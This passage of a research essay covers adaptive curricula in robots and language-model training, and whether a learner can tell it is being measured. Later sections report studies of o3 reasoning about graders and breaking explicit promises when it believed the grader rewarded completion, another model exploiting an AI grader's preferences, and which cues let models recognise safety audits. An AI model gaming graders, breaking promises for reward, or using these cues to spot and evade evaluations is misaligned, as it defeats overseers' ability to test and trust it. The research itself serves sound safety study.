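Oudeyer and colleagues call their method intelligent adaptive curiosity. The robot stores what it sensed, what it did and what happened next. The program gradually divides these experiences into regions, each with its own predictor and list of past errors. It measures progress in a region by averaging the latest errors, typically about 25, and subtracting the result from the same average 15 errors earlier. The robot then compares several possible actions and usually takes the one that leads into the region with the most progress.

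Without the separate lists, a robot that compared its current error with its error a minute earlier would appear to improve whenever it switched from a hard activity to an easy one.

In a simulation, a two-wheeled robot could make sounds, and a toy reacted to their pitch. At some pitches the toy moved at random. At others it jumped to the robot, so the distance between them was always close to zero. At the remaining pitches the toy stood still, and the distance depended on how the robot drove its wheels. The robot tried to predict this distance. After about 250 steps of trying everything, it concentrated on making the toy jump, which was easy to predict, and later on the pitches that made the toy stand still. It rarely chose the pitches that made the toy move at random. It learned how its wheels affected the distance to the still toy about 2.6 times as fast as a robot that acted at random.

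The researchers also put a Sony robot dog on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and another it could hit. They then ran 200 simulated versions of the experiment. In 34% of them, the robot first concentrated on looking around, then on biting and hitting without aiming at the right toys, and later on biting and hitting the right ones. In every run it went through a period of repeatedly biting the right toy, and in 78% it went through one of repeatedly hitting the right toy. The researchers chose the toys, the movements and the rule for measuring progress, but not the order of the activities. Someone who saw only that order might suspect a lesson plan, since the simplest movements came first.

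Children also organise much of their own play. Oudeyer and colleagues say that it is extremely difficult to get an infant to play with a toy an adult has chosen if other things are around. Gaven and colleagues cite several experiments in which people who could choose their activities used their own progress as a guide. Games that stay just within a child's ability are therefore weak evidence that an adult is choosing them.

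A preference for progress also does not reliably lead a learner to things that respond to it. *Developmental Curiosity and Social Interaction in Virtual Agents* describes a virtual infant in a room with two balls and a scripted caregiver, who started a game if the infant pointed at the caregiver or a ball. An infant that acted at random set off a game in 39% of episodes. Infants rewarded for learning progress did so in 42% or 14%, depending on how progress was measured, compared with 91% for infants rewarded for novelty and 87% for those rewarded for uncertainty. Each reward had only three runs, but the differences are large. A learner that chooses activities by progress may therefore collect less evidence of responsiveness than one that looks for novelty.

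### The same rule in an outside program

In teacher–student curriculum learning, a separate program, the teacher, measures the learner's progress. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel, 2026) discusses the version by Matiisen and colleagues. Their teacher smooths the learner's scores on each task and estimates how fast they are changing. It favours the tasks with the fastest change in either direction but sometimes tries others, as a gambler might with slot machines whose payouts keep shifting.

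ALP-GMM does this for tasks with continuous settings, such as the height and spacing of the stumps on a walking track. Portelas, Hofmann and Oudeyer (2020), in *Trying AGAIN instead of Trying Longer*, describe how it works:

1. After each track, the program finds the most similar earlier track and takes the absolute difference between the learner's two scores.
2. After every 250 tracks, it groups the recent ones into between two and ten clusters, according to their settings and the progress on them.
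3. It picks a cluster with probability proportional to its average progress, and draws the next track from that cluster. One track in ten is random instead.

ALP-GMM compares single attempts, so chance differences in score can count as progress. A learner whose scores on some tracks vary by chance may therefore keep getting those tracks.

Oudeyer and colleagues note that the part of a reinforcement-learning system that gives rewards can be inside or outside the agent. The same is true of the part that chooses tasks. Suppose one learner applies a progress rule to its own scores, while an external program applies the same rule to a second learner's scores. If the scores and random numbers are the same in both cases, the tasks will be too. The likelihood ratio between the two arrangements is therefore 1, however long the sequence continues. In both arrangements something measures the learner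 and the tasks depend on the learner, but the tasks are not evidence of whether the measuring happens inside or outside it.

A learner could better tell whether it or an outside program was choosing its tasks if it remembered its choice before each task arrived. But if it always chose by the progress rule, an outside program with the same rule and scores might make the same choice, say, 90% of the time. Receiving the task it had chosen would then favour self-choice by a likelihood ratio of only 1/0.9, or about 1.1.

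To find out more, the learner would sometimes have to choose tasks that the rule would not select. Suppose there are 100 kinds of task and the learner picks one at random. If its choice controls what comes next, that kind of task will certainly follow. If an outside program selects tasks regardless of that choice, the chance of a match is 1%, so a single match gives a likelihood ratio of 100. The robot that watches static could run this test by asking for more static when it had no progress left to make there.

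Success would show that the learner controls its tasks, but people could still be recording every choice. If it failed, that would show that something else influences the tasks, which might be another part of the learner's own program. A learner with no memory of its choices could also mistake its own selection for someone else's.

### A curriculum made for an earlier learner

The tasks may also have followed a different learner's progress. ALP-GMM spends much of its time searching for tracks on which progress is possible, so Portelas, Hofmann and Oudeyer looked for a way to reuse what it finds. Their method, AGAIN, first trains a walker with ALP-GMM for 10 million steps and saves the clusters ALP-GMM used. It then discards the clusters with little progress and starts again with an untrained walker of the same design.

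The researchers compared several ways of using the saved clusters. A timed replay moves through them one stage every 250 tracks, whatever the new walker does. An unordered replay mixes all the stages together. A reward-paced replay moves on only when the new walker's average reward matches the earlier walker's at that stage, so it still responds to the new walker. AGAIN combines a replay with a live version of ALP-GMM.

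The table shows the percentage of test tracks that walkers mastered, averaged over 30 runs of each method. The live ALP-GMM walkers trained for 20 million steps. The replay walkers trained for 10 million steps, after their predecessors had trained for 10 million.

| Curriculum | Responds to the new walker | Ordinary legs | Short legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tracks | No | 20.9% | 2.5% |
| Live ALP-GMM | Yes | 38.6% | 10.2% |
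| Timed replay | No | 43.5% | 13.5% |
| Unordered replay | No | 44.3% | 14.5% |
| Reward-paced replay | Yes | 43.5% | 13.4% |
| AGAIN with reward-paced replay | Yes | 41.6% | 19.0% |

With ordinary legs, the timed replay did significantly better than live ALP-GMM, although it did not adjust to the walker being trained. With short legs, AGAIN with a reward-paced replay was the only method in the table to do significantly better than live ALP-GMM. In 16 of the 30 preliminary runs with short legs, the first walker had mastered no test tracks by the end, so there was often little worth replaying.

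A learner therefore can't conclude from doing well on its tasks that the tasks are being adjusted to its progress. Unordered replay did just as well, so these results don't show that the ordered replay was well timed for the new walker. For walkers with ordinary legs, the choice of tracks seems to have mattered more than their timing.

Order mattered much more in a simpler test. *Meta Automatic Curriculum Learning* (Portelas, Romac and colleagues, 2020) replaced the walker with a grid of 400 cells, each standing for a group of similar tasks. At first only one cell gives any reward, and enough practice in a cell unlocks its neighbours. The simulated learners came in four types, each starting in a different cell. The method drew on records of 128 earlier learners trained with ALP-GMM. A timed replay from a learner of the same type scored an average of 88.9, compared with 84.6 for live ALP-GMM.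 An unordered replay from the same type scored 15.1, and a timed replay from a randomly chosen learner scored 30.3. The timing could therefore fit a new learner well, but only if the earlier learner had been similar.

A timed replay puts a learner in much the same position as the yoked infants, although the program draws fresh tasks from the saved clusters and skips the stages without much progress. A more important difference is how soon the replay falls out of step with the learner. Infants make sounds at irregular moments, so replies timed to one child's sounds soon stop matching another's. But two walkers of the same design may improve on the same tracks at about the same time, so a replay of the first walker's curriculum could stay in step with the second for a whole run.

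Suppose the tasks change ten times, and each time a live teacher has a 90% chance of making the change just as the learner stops improving. A replay of the curriculum from a similar earlier learner might have an 80% chance. Ten well-timed changes would favour the live teacher by a factor of only (0.9/0.8)¹⁰, or about 3.2, if the changes are independent. If the new learner developed so differently that the replay had only a 30% chance each time, the factor would be 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. As under SHED, only a learner unlike its predecessors would get strong evidence, and it may be unable to tell that it is unlike them.

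The second paper also applied AGAIN to learners with different bodies. Some walked on two legs and others swung from walls by their arms, and their limbs varied in length. After 2 million steps, the program gave each new learner 225 test tracks, looked for earlier learners with similar scores and took its replay from the one that had finished best. Learners trained this way mastered an average of 41% of their final test tracks, compared with 31% under ALP-GMM alone. AGAIN continued to respond to the new learner after the test. But if the program had followed the test with a plain timed replay, the tasks would have depended on the learner only through that one early measurement. Such a learner might find its tasks well matched and wrongly infer that something was still measuring it to choose them.

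### Language models and their own progress

Tracking progress separately on each of many thousands of tasks is impractical. Gaven and colleagues addressed this in a text game where an agent picks up objects, grows plants from water and seeds, and uses the plants to raise animals. They used up to 100,000 goals to test the estimates of progress and 25,000 for the main training runs. About 80% of the goals were impossible because the scene lacked something the agent needed.

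MAGELLAN uses a small language model to estimate the agent's chance of achieving a given goal. It also keeps older versions of this estimator, and measures learning progress as the absolute difference between the current estimate and an older one. Because similar goals have similar representations in the model, practice on one also updates the estimates for others. Among the methods that didn't rely on people to group the goals, MAGELLAN was the only one whose agents reached at least 90% success in every category. On goals the agent had never practised, MAGELLAN's estimates of the success rate were off by 0.11 on average, but by 0.30 for the hardest category, raising carnivores.

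Gaven and colleagues describe this as an agent's ability to monitor its own competence, but they trained two separate sets of added weights on the same initial language model, one to act in the game and one to estimate success. A short selection rule then picked goals in proportion to their estimated progress, with some random choices. The part that acts receives a goal in its prompt, just as it would if an outside program had picked it. It has no record of a choice and, unlike a model that writes its own training configuration, does not choose the goal. MAGELLAN's goals are self-chosen only if the estimator and the selection rule count as parts of the learner.

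A language model can also advise a teacher. Pappalardo and colleagues point out that always choosing the task with the most progress is the best policy if all tasks matter equally, practice on one doesn't affect the others, and practice now doesn't change what the learner can learn later. These conditions seldom hold. Past progress also can't be used to choose among tasks the learner has never solved. Before training began, they therefore asked a language model which of 256 goals in the game Craftax would help with which others, and what the learner should master before attempting each. The teacher combined these judgments with measured progress. This led to substantial headway on some individual target goals where using progress alone had led to little or none.

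This teacher may provide better evidence of a purpose than ALP-GMM does. Suppose a learner is improving equally fast at two tasks, but repeatedly gets the one that will help it reach a particular distant goal. Nothing in a rule that uses only past scores would favor that task. However, a learner that could plan ahead might choose the same task for itself, so the preference would not show that the planner was outside the learner.

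When language models choose their own goals, their choices often look quite unlike a progress-based curriculum. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) compared five models with 175 people in a potion-brewing game. Each of the six potions had a secret recipe of two or four ingredients. After some practice, players chose which potion to attempt on each of 144 turns, then took a surprise test on all six.

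People tended to learn one recipe after another and then rehearse them. They brewed the chosen potion correctly on 40% of turns and scored 64% on the test. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B succeeded more often than people during the free turns but did much worse on the test, because they tended to keep brewing a potion they had already worked out, whereas a learner guided by progress would have moved on. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to the human pattern and had nearly perfect test scores. Asking models to reason step by step or to act like human participants made little difference to most of these results. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, but GPT-5.4 also differed from people when it played the original version on screen.

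Suppose a model has GPT-5's habits and accurate information about them. If it found that its tasks had changed each time its progress levelled off, its own choices would be a poor explanation. The potion game also gave the models more direct evidence, because every prompt included their earlier choices. MAGELLAN's acting part has no such record. But the record is only text, and whoever assembles the prompt could insert choices that the model never made.

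## Language models trained on tasks matched to their ability

Most language models in training do not choose their problems or have access to a record of earlier ones. Developers give them problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums, puzzles and coding exercises, and reward correct answers. Even so, the problems the models learn from tend to be near the limit of their ability, partly because of how a widely used training method turns rewards into changes to the weights.

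### Problems that split the answers

The method, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, has the model answer each problem several times and compares the answers with one another. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, Li and colleagues give the score for each answer as

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Suppose the model answers a problem eight times, earning 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is about 2.47 and each wrong answer's is about −0.35, according to *NGRPO* (2025). If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the rewards don't change the weights.

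An even split between correct and incorrect answers has the largest effect. The absolute values of the advantages add up to 4.95 when one answer in eight is correct and to 7.48 when four are. The total is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of correct answers, so it peaks at one half, as learnability does. A wide range of problems is still useful. A model that solves a problem half the time has about a 99% chance of giving both correct and incorrect answers in a group of eight. The chance falls to 57% at a success rate of 10% or 90%, and to 8% at 99%.

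As a model improves, it answers more of its problems correctly on every attempt, and those problems contribute nothing to training. *DAPO* (2025) proposed dynamic sampling, in which the program draws extra problems and discards those with all answers right or all wrong, until it has a full batch. *ZGCM-1* (2026) reports the same practice for an open model built for mathematics and search. In *Where Groups Split* (2026), the program tries up to four extra groups of answers to a problem before dropping it for that step. *NGRPO* instead adds an imaginary perfect answer to each group, so that the model can also learn from problems it always fails.

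Dynamic sampling makes the curriculum adaptive, but a model has little chance of detecting this, because the program discards problems only after the model has answered them like any others. Even without this filter, and with a fixed list of problems in a fixed order, the rewards in GRPO change the weights only through problems that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails. In both cases, which problems change the weights depends on the model's current ability. A model whose only record of training is in its weights might therefore find it very hard to tell a fixed list from an adaptive one.

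### A difficulty level for every kind of problem

Dynamic sampling reacts to answers the model has already given. Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *RLVE*, adjust the difficulty before the model sees a problem. They wrote 400 programs that each generate one kind of problem and check the answers, such as sorting a list, completing a Sudoku or finding an integral. Each has a difficulty level, which for sorting sets the length of the list. The rule for raising it is simple:

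1. Every kind of problem starts at level 0.
2. For each new problem, the program picks a level at random from the current range.
3. It counts the model's attempts and correct answers at the top level of that range.
4. After a minimum number of attempts, it raises the top level by one if at least 90% were correct. It then restarts the count, whether or not the level rose.
5. If the range has become wider than a set limit, the program also raises the bottom level.

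With a limit of four levels, for example, the range becomes 3 to 6 when the top level reaches 6.

This rule would produce a different pattern of success rates from a teacher that keeps the rate near one half. Success at the top level climbs to 90%, drops when harder problems arrive and climbs again. The levels never fall, so a model that got worse would not receive easier problems. The only evidence of tracking would be a delay before harder problems arrived, because the program waits until the model reaches 90%, while a timetable would move on regardless.

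The different kinds of problem could provide another clue if the model could compare their levels. After 400 steps of training on 256 kinds at once, the top levels ranged from 0 to 12. These differences would reflect the model's strengths and weaknesses, and a timetable could reproduce them only if its writer had known those strengths and weaknesses in advance. But the model can't compare levels within a prompt that contains a single problem, and the training program keeps the counts outside the model.

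Adapting the levels did help. Zeng and colleagues trained one model on sorting and, separately, on multiplication. When they fixed the range at levels 0 to 1, the share of problems with mixed results eventually fell to zero, and learning stopped. Fixed ranges of 0 to 20 and 0 to 100 still supplied useful problems, but a much smaller share than the adaptive range did. In training on all 256 kinds of problem, models given a fixed range of 0 to 20 also did worse than those given the adaptive range, even though the fixed range included every level the adaptive one had reached.

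A small model that had stopped improving on its old problems gained an average of 3.37 percentage points on six benchmarks after about 1,100 GPU-hours with RLVE. Training it on the old problems for another 3,600 GPU-hours instead added only 0.49 points. This is the most striking result, but it is weaker evidence for adaptation because the comparison changed the kinds of problem as well as the way the program chose them.

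### A model that reads its own failure report

In *From Trainee to Trainer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) give a model a detailed report of its failures and ask it for the next training settings, whereas RLVE does not give its count to the model. The four-billion-parameter model learns to plan routes for two agents across a grid without letting them collide or fall into holes. The grids range from 3 by 3 to 10 by 10 squares, and each of the three training rounds uses 4,000 problems.

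After each round, the program tests the current version of the model on a fixed set of problems. It reports how many routes were valid and how many were optimal for each grid size, and counts failures such as collisions and moves off the grid. The same version of the model then receives this report, along with a short history of earlier settings and results. For each grid size, it sets the share of the next problems, the number of holes and how often one agent should have to wait for another. The program corrects any settings that break its rules and generates the new problems.

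In its first design, the model gave the largest grids only 5% of the problems. In the next, it cut that share to 3% and moved some of the training to 7-by-7 grids. The final model produced valid routes in 51.67% of tests with three agents, although it had trained with only two. The same model trained on one randomly chosen group of settings produced them in 40.42%.

Chen and colleagues also had the original, untrained model write the settings, and the score fell to 45.21%. They interpret this as evidence that training improved the model's ability to diagnose its own weaknesses. But training on routes may only have taught the model what makes a route difficult. A better test would be to give it a report on a different learner and see whether its designs for that learner were worse.

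The design prompt explicitly states that somebody is measuring a learner and using the results to choose its next problems, so that it can master basic skills and apply them with more agents. However, the prompt calls the learner "an AI model" without saying that it is the model reading the prompt. A capable model might guess this, but these results don't show that this one did, since it could have designed sensible problems without knowing that it was the learner.

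The information also stays separate from the tasks. The report appears in the design prompt but is no longer in the model's context when it next has to plan a route. The rewards depend on the routes.

### What o3 wrote about graders

A model may think about graders even if nobody gives it a report. In March 2026, OpenAI published a study by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of how one model's written reasoning changed during training. They examined successive versions of o3, a reasoning model, produced during reinforcement learning intended to improve its abilities, before any training for safety or alignment (training to make the model act as its developers intend).

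Schoen and Nitishinskaya borrow the term "metagaming" from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. A model metagames when it reasons about grading or oversight that isn't part of the task as described. For example, a model given a coding task with no mention of hidden tests might still consider what such tests could check.

The study distinguishes this from alignment-evaluation awareness, in which the model recognises that it is being tested on whether it behaves well. On alignment tests, the share of samples in which o3 expressed this awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training had included no such tests. On capability tests, which were hard engineering tasks, the share stayed at zero. Broader metagaming, which an automated monitor identified by reading the model's reasoning, increased on both kinds of test.

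Early in training, the model rarely used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". Later it used them more often, and more often to refer to something outside the story. A scoreboard belongs in a story about a football match, but in a story about keeping records at a water treatment plant it probably stands for whatever is grading the model. Schoen and Nitishinskaya had to read many samples by hand to find these words.

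In one scenario, which involved records at a treatment plant, metagaming became steadily more common while the reasoning stayed about the same length. The increase there therefore can't be due to longer reasoning, which gives a model more opportunities to mention a grader.

In another scenario, the researchers told the model that it was in an evaluation and that a score above some threshold would prevent its deployment. Reasoning about the evaluation increased during training in this version, but not in a second version where a score below the threshold would prevent deployment. The researchers told the model about the evaluation in both versions, so the counts partly measure how useful that reasoning was to the model.

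When the researchers asked o3 afterwards whether samples came from an evaluation or from real use, its ability to tell them apart did not significantly improve over the same period. They suggest that the model may have become more likely to mention being tested without getting better at recognising tests. It also used "evaluation" and "training" almost interchangeably in places, so it is hard to tell exactly what it believed.

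Most of the reasoning quoted in the study is about measurement, such as hidden tests and scoring, though some of it suggests an observer who might inspect the model's work. In the quoted passages, the model never infers an observer from tasks that became harder as it improved. The closest case comes from the comments under *Metagaming matters for training evaluation and oversight*, the study's announcement on the forum LessWrong. A co-author writes there that the model sometimes "remembers" being honest on a similar earlier task and receiving a penalty. An accurate memory like this could help a model connect its results with its later tasks. But the model may have hallucinated some of the similar tasks it mentions, according to the study.

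The study doesn't report how OpenAI chose o3's training problems, and it doesn't compare adaptive with fixed selection. An experiment could compare them by training one copy of a model on an adaptive curriculum and another on a replay of the curriculum from a different model that learned at a different speed.

### Knowledge from before reinforcement learning

The o3 results also have explanations that don't require adaptive tasks. In pretraining, the first stage of training, language models learn to predict large amounts of human writing, including a great deal about exams and testing. A model could therefore recognise an exam question before its first reinforcement-learning task.

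Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for this kind of knowledge in six open models. They wrote 16 pairs of prompts in which one prompt told the model it was talking to a real user and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They used the average difference in the model's internal activity between the two as a scale for scoring real conversations and questions from an honesty test. Given one of each, they could use the scale to pick out the test question more than 70% of the time in every model when they measured activity at the best layer, compared with 50% for guessing.

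They also examined two of the models, both from the Olmo3 family, at earlier stages of training. The distinction was already present after pretraining. It became clearer after the models trained on example answers and changed little after that. Since the pretrained versions had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, an adaptive curriculum could not have produced the distinction.

The larger Olmo3 model's answers changed more. The share with at least a weak sign of evaluation awareness was 0.9% after pretraining, 3.4% after training on example answers and 6.1% after the final, reasoning-focused stage. As with o3, the model talked about evaluation more often, but its ability to recognise evaluations did not improve to match. The smaller Olmo3 model showed no such late increase.

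The internal scale may reflect the models' recognition of exam-like wording, because user conversations and test questions differ in style as well as purpose. The scale was also almost useless for predicting which prompts would lead a model to write about evaluation.

o3's use of the name "Redwood" is another sign that it was drawing on what it had read. In five of the alignment scenarios, the model wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI", usually in connection with deception, evaluation or alignment. Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation. A maze-solver could not learn that name from mazes, even if they were closely adjusted to its progress.

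The LessWrong essay *Models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* objects to the idea of reasoning "outside the story". It argues that any capable language model considers what kind of real-world process produced the text it receives, and that the person who wrote a test scenario is part of that process. In the comments, Schoen agrees that the definition needs work but maintains that reasoning about monitoring is really different when the task never mentions it.

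If the essay is right, a language model can infer that an examiner exists from a single question on a fixed list, without comparing two tasks.

### Why it can pay to think about the grader

Pretraining can explain where o3 got the idea of a grader, but not why it mentioned graders more as reinforcement learning went on. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, argue that working out what a grader rewards is a strategy that earns high scores on many tasks. More training should therefore make it more common.

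They tested whether o3's behaviour depended on its beliefs about the grader. They took an early and a late version from the same training run and trained two copies of each on invented documents. In the documents for one copy, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while company leaders valued honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. They then gave each copy a coding task it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

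| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewards completion | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In 14 other coding tests, the researchers used documents about preferences in programming style. Later versions generally followed the grader more, but their choices changed little when the conflict was between two other authorities, such as users and company leaders. This suggests that later versions had not just become more easily influenced by documents of any kind. The size of the increase varied between tests, and all the versions came from one training run.

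This result also bears on the distinction the essay *Models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* draws between flexible pursuit of reward and habits that happened to be rewarded in training. A model that wrote "scoreboard" out of habit might not believe anything about a scoreboard. But the late version of o3 changed its behaviour when its beliefs about the grader changed, which a fixed habit wouldn't explain. The essay's author accepts that models adapt to what they think graders want, but attributes many of their everyday quirks to habit. Even flexible pursuit of reward requires only a belief that something measures the answers, and the grader in the invented documents was an automated process.

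*Metagaming matters for training evaluation and oversight* includes an informal rule for predicting where this reasoning will appear. One author suggests imagining a model trained only on capability tasks with outcome rewards, and asking when thinking about feedback would have helped it. Under this rule, we would expect a model to think about graders where doing so had raised its score. The author reports that o3's reasoning on ordinary bug-fixing tasks often focused on a grader in a similar way, but that its reasoning on some other kinds of task almost never did.

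Anthropic found a similar pattern in its June 2026 report on another model, Claude Mythos 5. The researchers looked for awareness of a grader using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. This awareness increased during training, mainly in coding tasks where another AI model graded the work and Mythos 5 could exploit the grader's preferences. It was low in records of real use inside the company. When the researchers suppressed the corresponding internal activity, the model earned less reward for its behaviour, and some habits of presentation, such as announcing that it had followed the instructions, became rarer. They studied the changes during training in a slightly different version of the model, so the final one may have developed differently.

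These results favour the payoff explanation over one based on adaptive tasks. If models inferred a grader from how their tasks adapted to them, awareness should have increased wherever the tasks adapted, even where the grader was hard to exploit. The comparison isn't decisive, because Anthropic doesn't specify which of these tasks adapted to the model.

An adaptive curriculum could also encourage reasoning about graders without giving the model any evidence of being watched. A good guess about what the grader will check can't improve the result on a problem the model always solves, but it may turn a failure into a success on one it solves half the time, and dynamic sampling fills training with problems of the second kind. So if a model on an adaptive curriculum wrote more about graders than one on a replay, it might have noticed that its tasks were being matched to its ability, or it might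 just have had more chances to benefit from such guesses.

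## Tests that adapt to the model during a conversation

A language model under test can often see how its problems have changed in response to its answers, which a model in training usually can't. Many safety tests are now conversations in which each message to the model depends on its last reply, and the whole exchange stays in its context. If responsiveness alone made a model suspect that something was watching it, these tests should be among the easiest to recognise.

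### An auditor that reads each reply

Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for such tests, in October 2025. A researcher writes a seed instruction describing what to test, such as whether a model will cheat on an impossible coding task. A language model called the auditor then invents a scenario and plays every part except the target, which is the model being tested. It writes the target's system prompt (the standing instructions at the start), the user's messages and the results of any tools the target tries to use. The auditor reads each of the target's replies before choosing its next move. At the end, another model scores the conversation for behaviour such as deception.

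The auditor's messages depend on the target's replies, the scores measure the target, and researchers use the scores for a purpose. The target sees only that the messages depend on its replies. This is weak evidence of an audit, because real users also respond to what a model writes and real computers respond to its commands. Suppose a message fits the model's last reply in 98% of turns in an audit and 95% of turns in ordinary use. Ten fitting messages would then favour an audit by a factor of only (0.98/0.95)¹⁰, or about 1.4. A maze-solver would learn a great deal from any sign of an agent, but a language model already expects someone at the other end of the conversation and has to work out whether it is a user or an examiner posing as one.

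In standard Petri, the auditor can also adapt without leaving a trace in the target's context, by undoing part of the conversation and trying something else. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, describe an experiment that used this feature to reduce the target's suspicion. They told the auditor to watch for any mention of a test, go back to before that point, rewrite its message and let the target reply again. The final versions of the conversations contained less stated suspicion. Some of that drop may be due to selection, since a second reply might omit the suspicion by chance even if the new message is no more realistic.

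### Criticism from a copy of the target

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, fitted audits to the target much more closely. They removed the undo feature, so each target kept the full record of the conversation, and limited the auditor to 30 moves. Their method, critique refinement, prepares each move as follows:

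1. The auditor drafts four versions of its next move.
2. A copy of the target reads each draft along with the conversation so far, and suggests how to make it look more like real use.
3. The auditor rewrites the draft. A copy of the target compares the new version with the best one so far and keeps whichever looks more real. Each draft goes through two rounds of criticism and rewriting.
4. The four winners enter a knockout tournament, again judged by a copy of the target. The target receives only the overall winner.

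Each move therefore takes 12 drafts, 8 critiques and 11 comparisons. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, this raised the cost of an audit from about $0.93 to $19. The copy that writes the critiques is told in its prompt that it is assisting an audit, but none of this reaches the target.

The researchers measured suspicion in two ways. For spoken suspicion, judge models rated how clearly the target indicated, without prompting, that it was in a test. This gives a lower bound on suspicion, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

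The other measure, realism win rate, is the share of comparisons in which a copy of the target picks an audit over a real conversation as more realistic. If the copy couldn't tell them apart, the audit would win about half the time. This measure is probably closer to an upper bound on the target's awareness of being tested, because the copy has the information that one transcript is a test and can compare the two side by side. The target sees only one conversation, and nobody asks it whether it is real.

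| Target | Realism win rate, ordinary audits | With critique refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

Spoken suspicion also fell for all four targets, though it was already very low for GPT-5.5. One of the researchers rated 65 transcripts by hand, nearly all without knowing which method had produced them. Of 52 matched comparisons based on these ratings, 31 showed less suspicion with refinement and 4 showed more. The check covered only transcripts that at least one judge model had flagged, so it could have missed suspicion that every judge overlooked.

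Copies of the target both shaped the audits and judged their realism, so the gains might be specific to one model's judgments. To test this, the researchers had Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 judge each other's coding audits, and the gains remained. Criticism also seems to matter more than selection. Sixteen rounds of criticism raised Sonnet 4.6's realism win rate from 9% to 34%, while choosing the best of up to eight drafts without criticism barely changed it.

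The refined audits also gave the targets more turns to notice that something was adapting to them. The share of audits that reached the 30-move limit rose from 9% to 38% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 18% to 72% for GPT-5.5. A test can therefore fit a model more closely and respond to it for longer while arousing less suspicion. But the method changed what the auditor wrote as well as how closely it fitted the target.

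### Content, pace and pressure

To find out what had changed, Ahlqvist and colleagues had judge models rate the auditor's side of each conversation on eight characteristics. Refined audits had more detailed scenarios and took longer to reach the behaviour under test. They also showed less open harmful intent and put less pressure on the target to act.

For example, one seed instruction makes the target a shopping assistant for an illegal drug market. In the ordinary audit, the system prompt states this and the user begins with a bare request for MDMA. Sonnet 4.6 refused nine times. In the refined audit, the system prompt resembles that of an ordinary online shop, and the user asks for sellers with good reviews after a bad experience with a scammer. Sonnet 4.6 searched the market and returned a ranked list, then corrected itself on the next turn.

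The targets sometimes noticed something like a purpose behind a sequence of requests. In the refined version of the drug-market audit, Opus 4.8 refused and pointed out that the user was splitting the request into smaller pieces. In another audit, a web-scraping project became more questionable with each ticket. Sonnet 4.6 mentioned "a pattern that's making me uncomfortable" in its reasoning, though it still helped with the next step. But a real user with bad intentions could send the same sequence of requests, so noticing a purpose doesn't show that the user is an examiner.

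One of the eight ratings measures how persistent and adaptive the auditor is. The lowest score is for a single attempt, and the highest is for repeated, varied attempts that respond to resistance. The instructions tell judges not to give a high score just because a conversation is long. Ahlqvist and colleagues don't mention this rating when they discuss how the audits changed, and they don't analyse whether it was related to suspicion. Such an analysis would be hard to interpret, because the rating combines adaptation with persistence and because an auditor that meets fewer refusals has less resistance to adapt to.

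In another comparison, the researchers gave the auditor more opportunity to adapt, but no criticism. They restored the undo feature and allowed 235 moves, which cost roughly as much as refinement. The attempts in which targets behaved worst were much less realistic than refined audits, and both Claude models voiced more suspicion in them. A persistent, adaptive auditor may reveal that it is running a test. However, these attempts were also several times longer than ordinary audits and often strayed from the seed instruction, and either difference could have made them look artificial.

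Better evidence comes from tests in which both the real and simulated computers responded to the model's commands. The researchers took the first message from each of 50 real coding sessions and had the auditor simulate what followed. Even with the more effective of their two techniques, copies of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 picked the simulation as the real session less than 20% of the time. Since both versions had the same task and both responded, something in the responses must have distinguished them.

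Giving the auditor real material can also make tests much more realistic. Kissane and colleagues supplied real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases for 50 audits that tempted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to cheat on coding tasks. The average realism win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, with no significant change in how often the model cheated. The auditor could respond to the model with or without this material, so the gain probably came mainly from the material.

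Kissane and colleagues also counted how often the judge gave each of four reasons when it correctly identified an audit: the transcript was too clean, the user behaved unrealistically, the pressure seemed artificial, or the tool results were inconsistent. They had picked these categories after skimming the judge's reasoning, so the absence of responsiveness from the list proves little. But inconsistent tool results are partly a failure to respond to what the target did. If a model deletes a file, a real computer won't show it again, whereas an auditor might forget the deletion. Inconsistencies became slightly more common with real codebases, perhaps because the auditor had more to keep track of. An audit would be more convincing if its tool results depended more reliably on the target's actions.

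In some scenarios, the task itself seems unrealistic, and adding real material helps little. When the target learned that it would be shut down and had a chance to prevent it, real material left the win rate near zero. A more detailed and plausible seed instruction raised it to 15.0%, and adding real material to that raised it only to 19.3%. Real conversations can also arouse suspicion because of what the user requests. Sonnet 4.5, acting as judge, found real conversations with harmful requests less realistic than real coding sessions. When Kissane and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 harmful requests from real users, about 1% of the responses mentioned a test.

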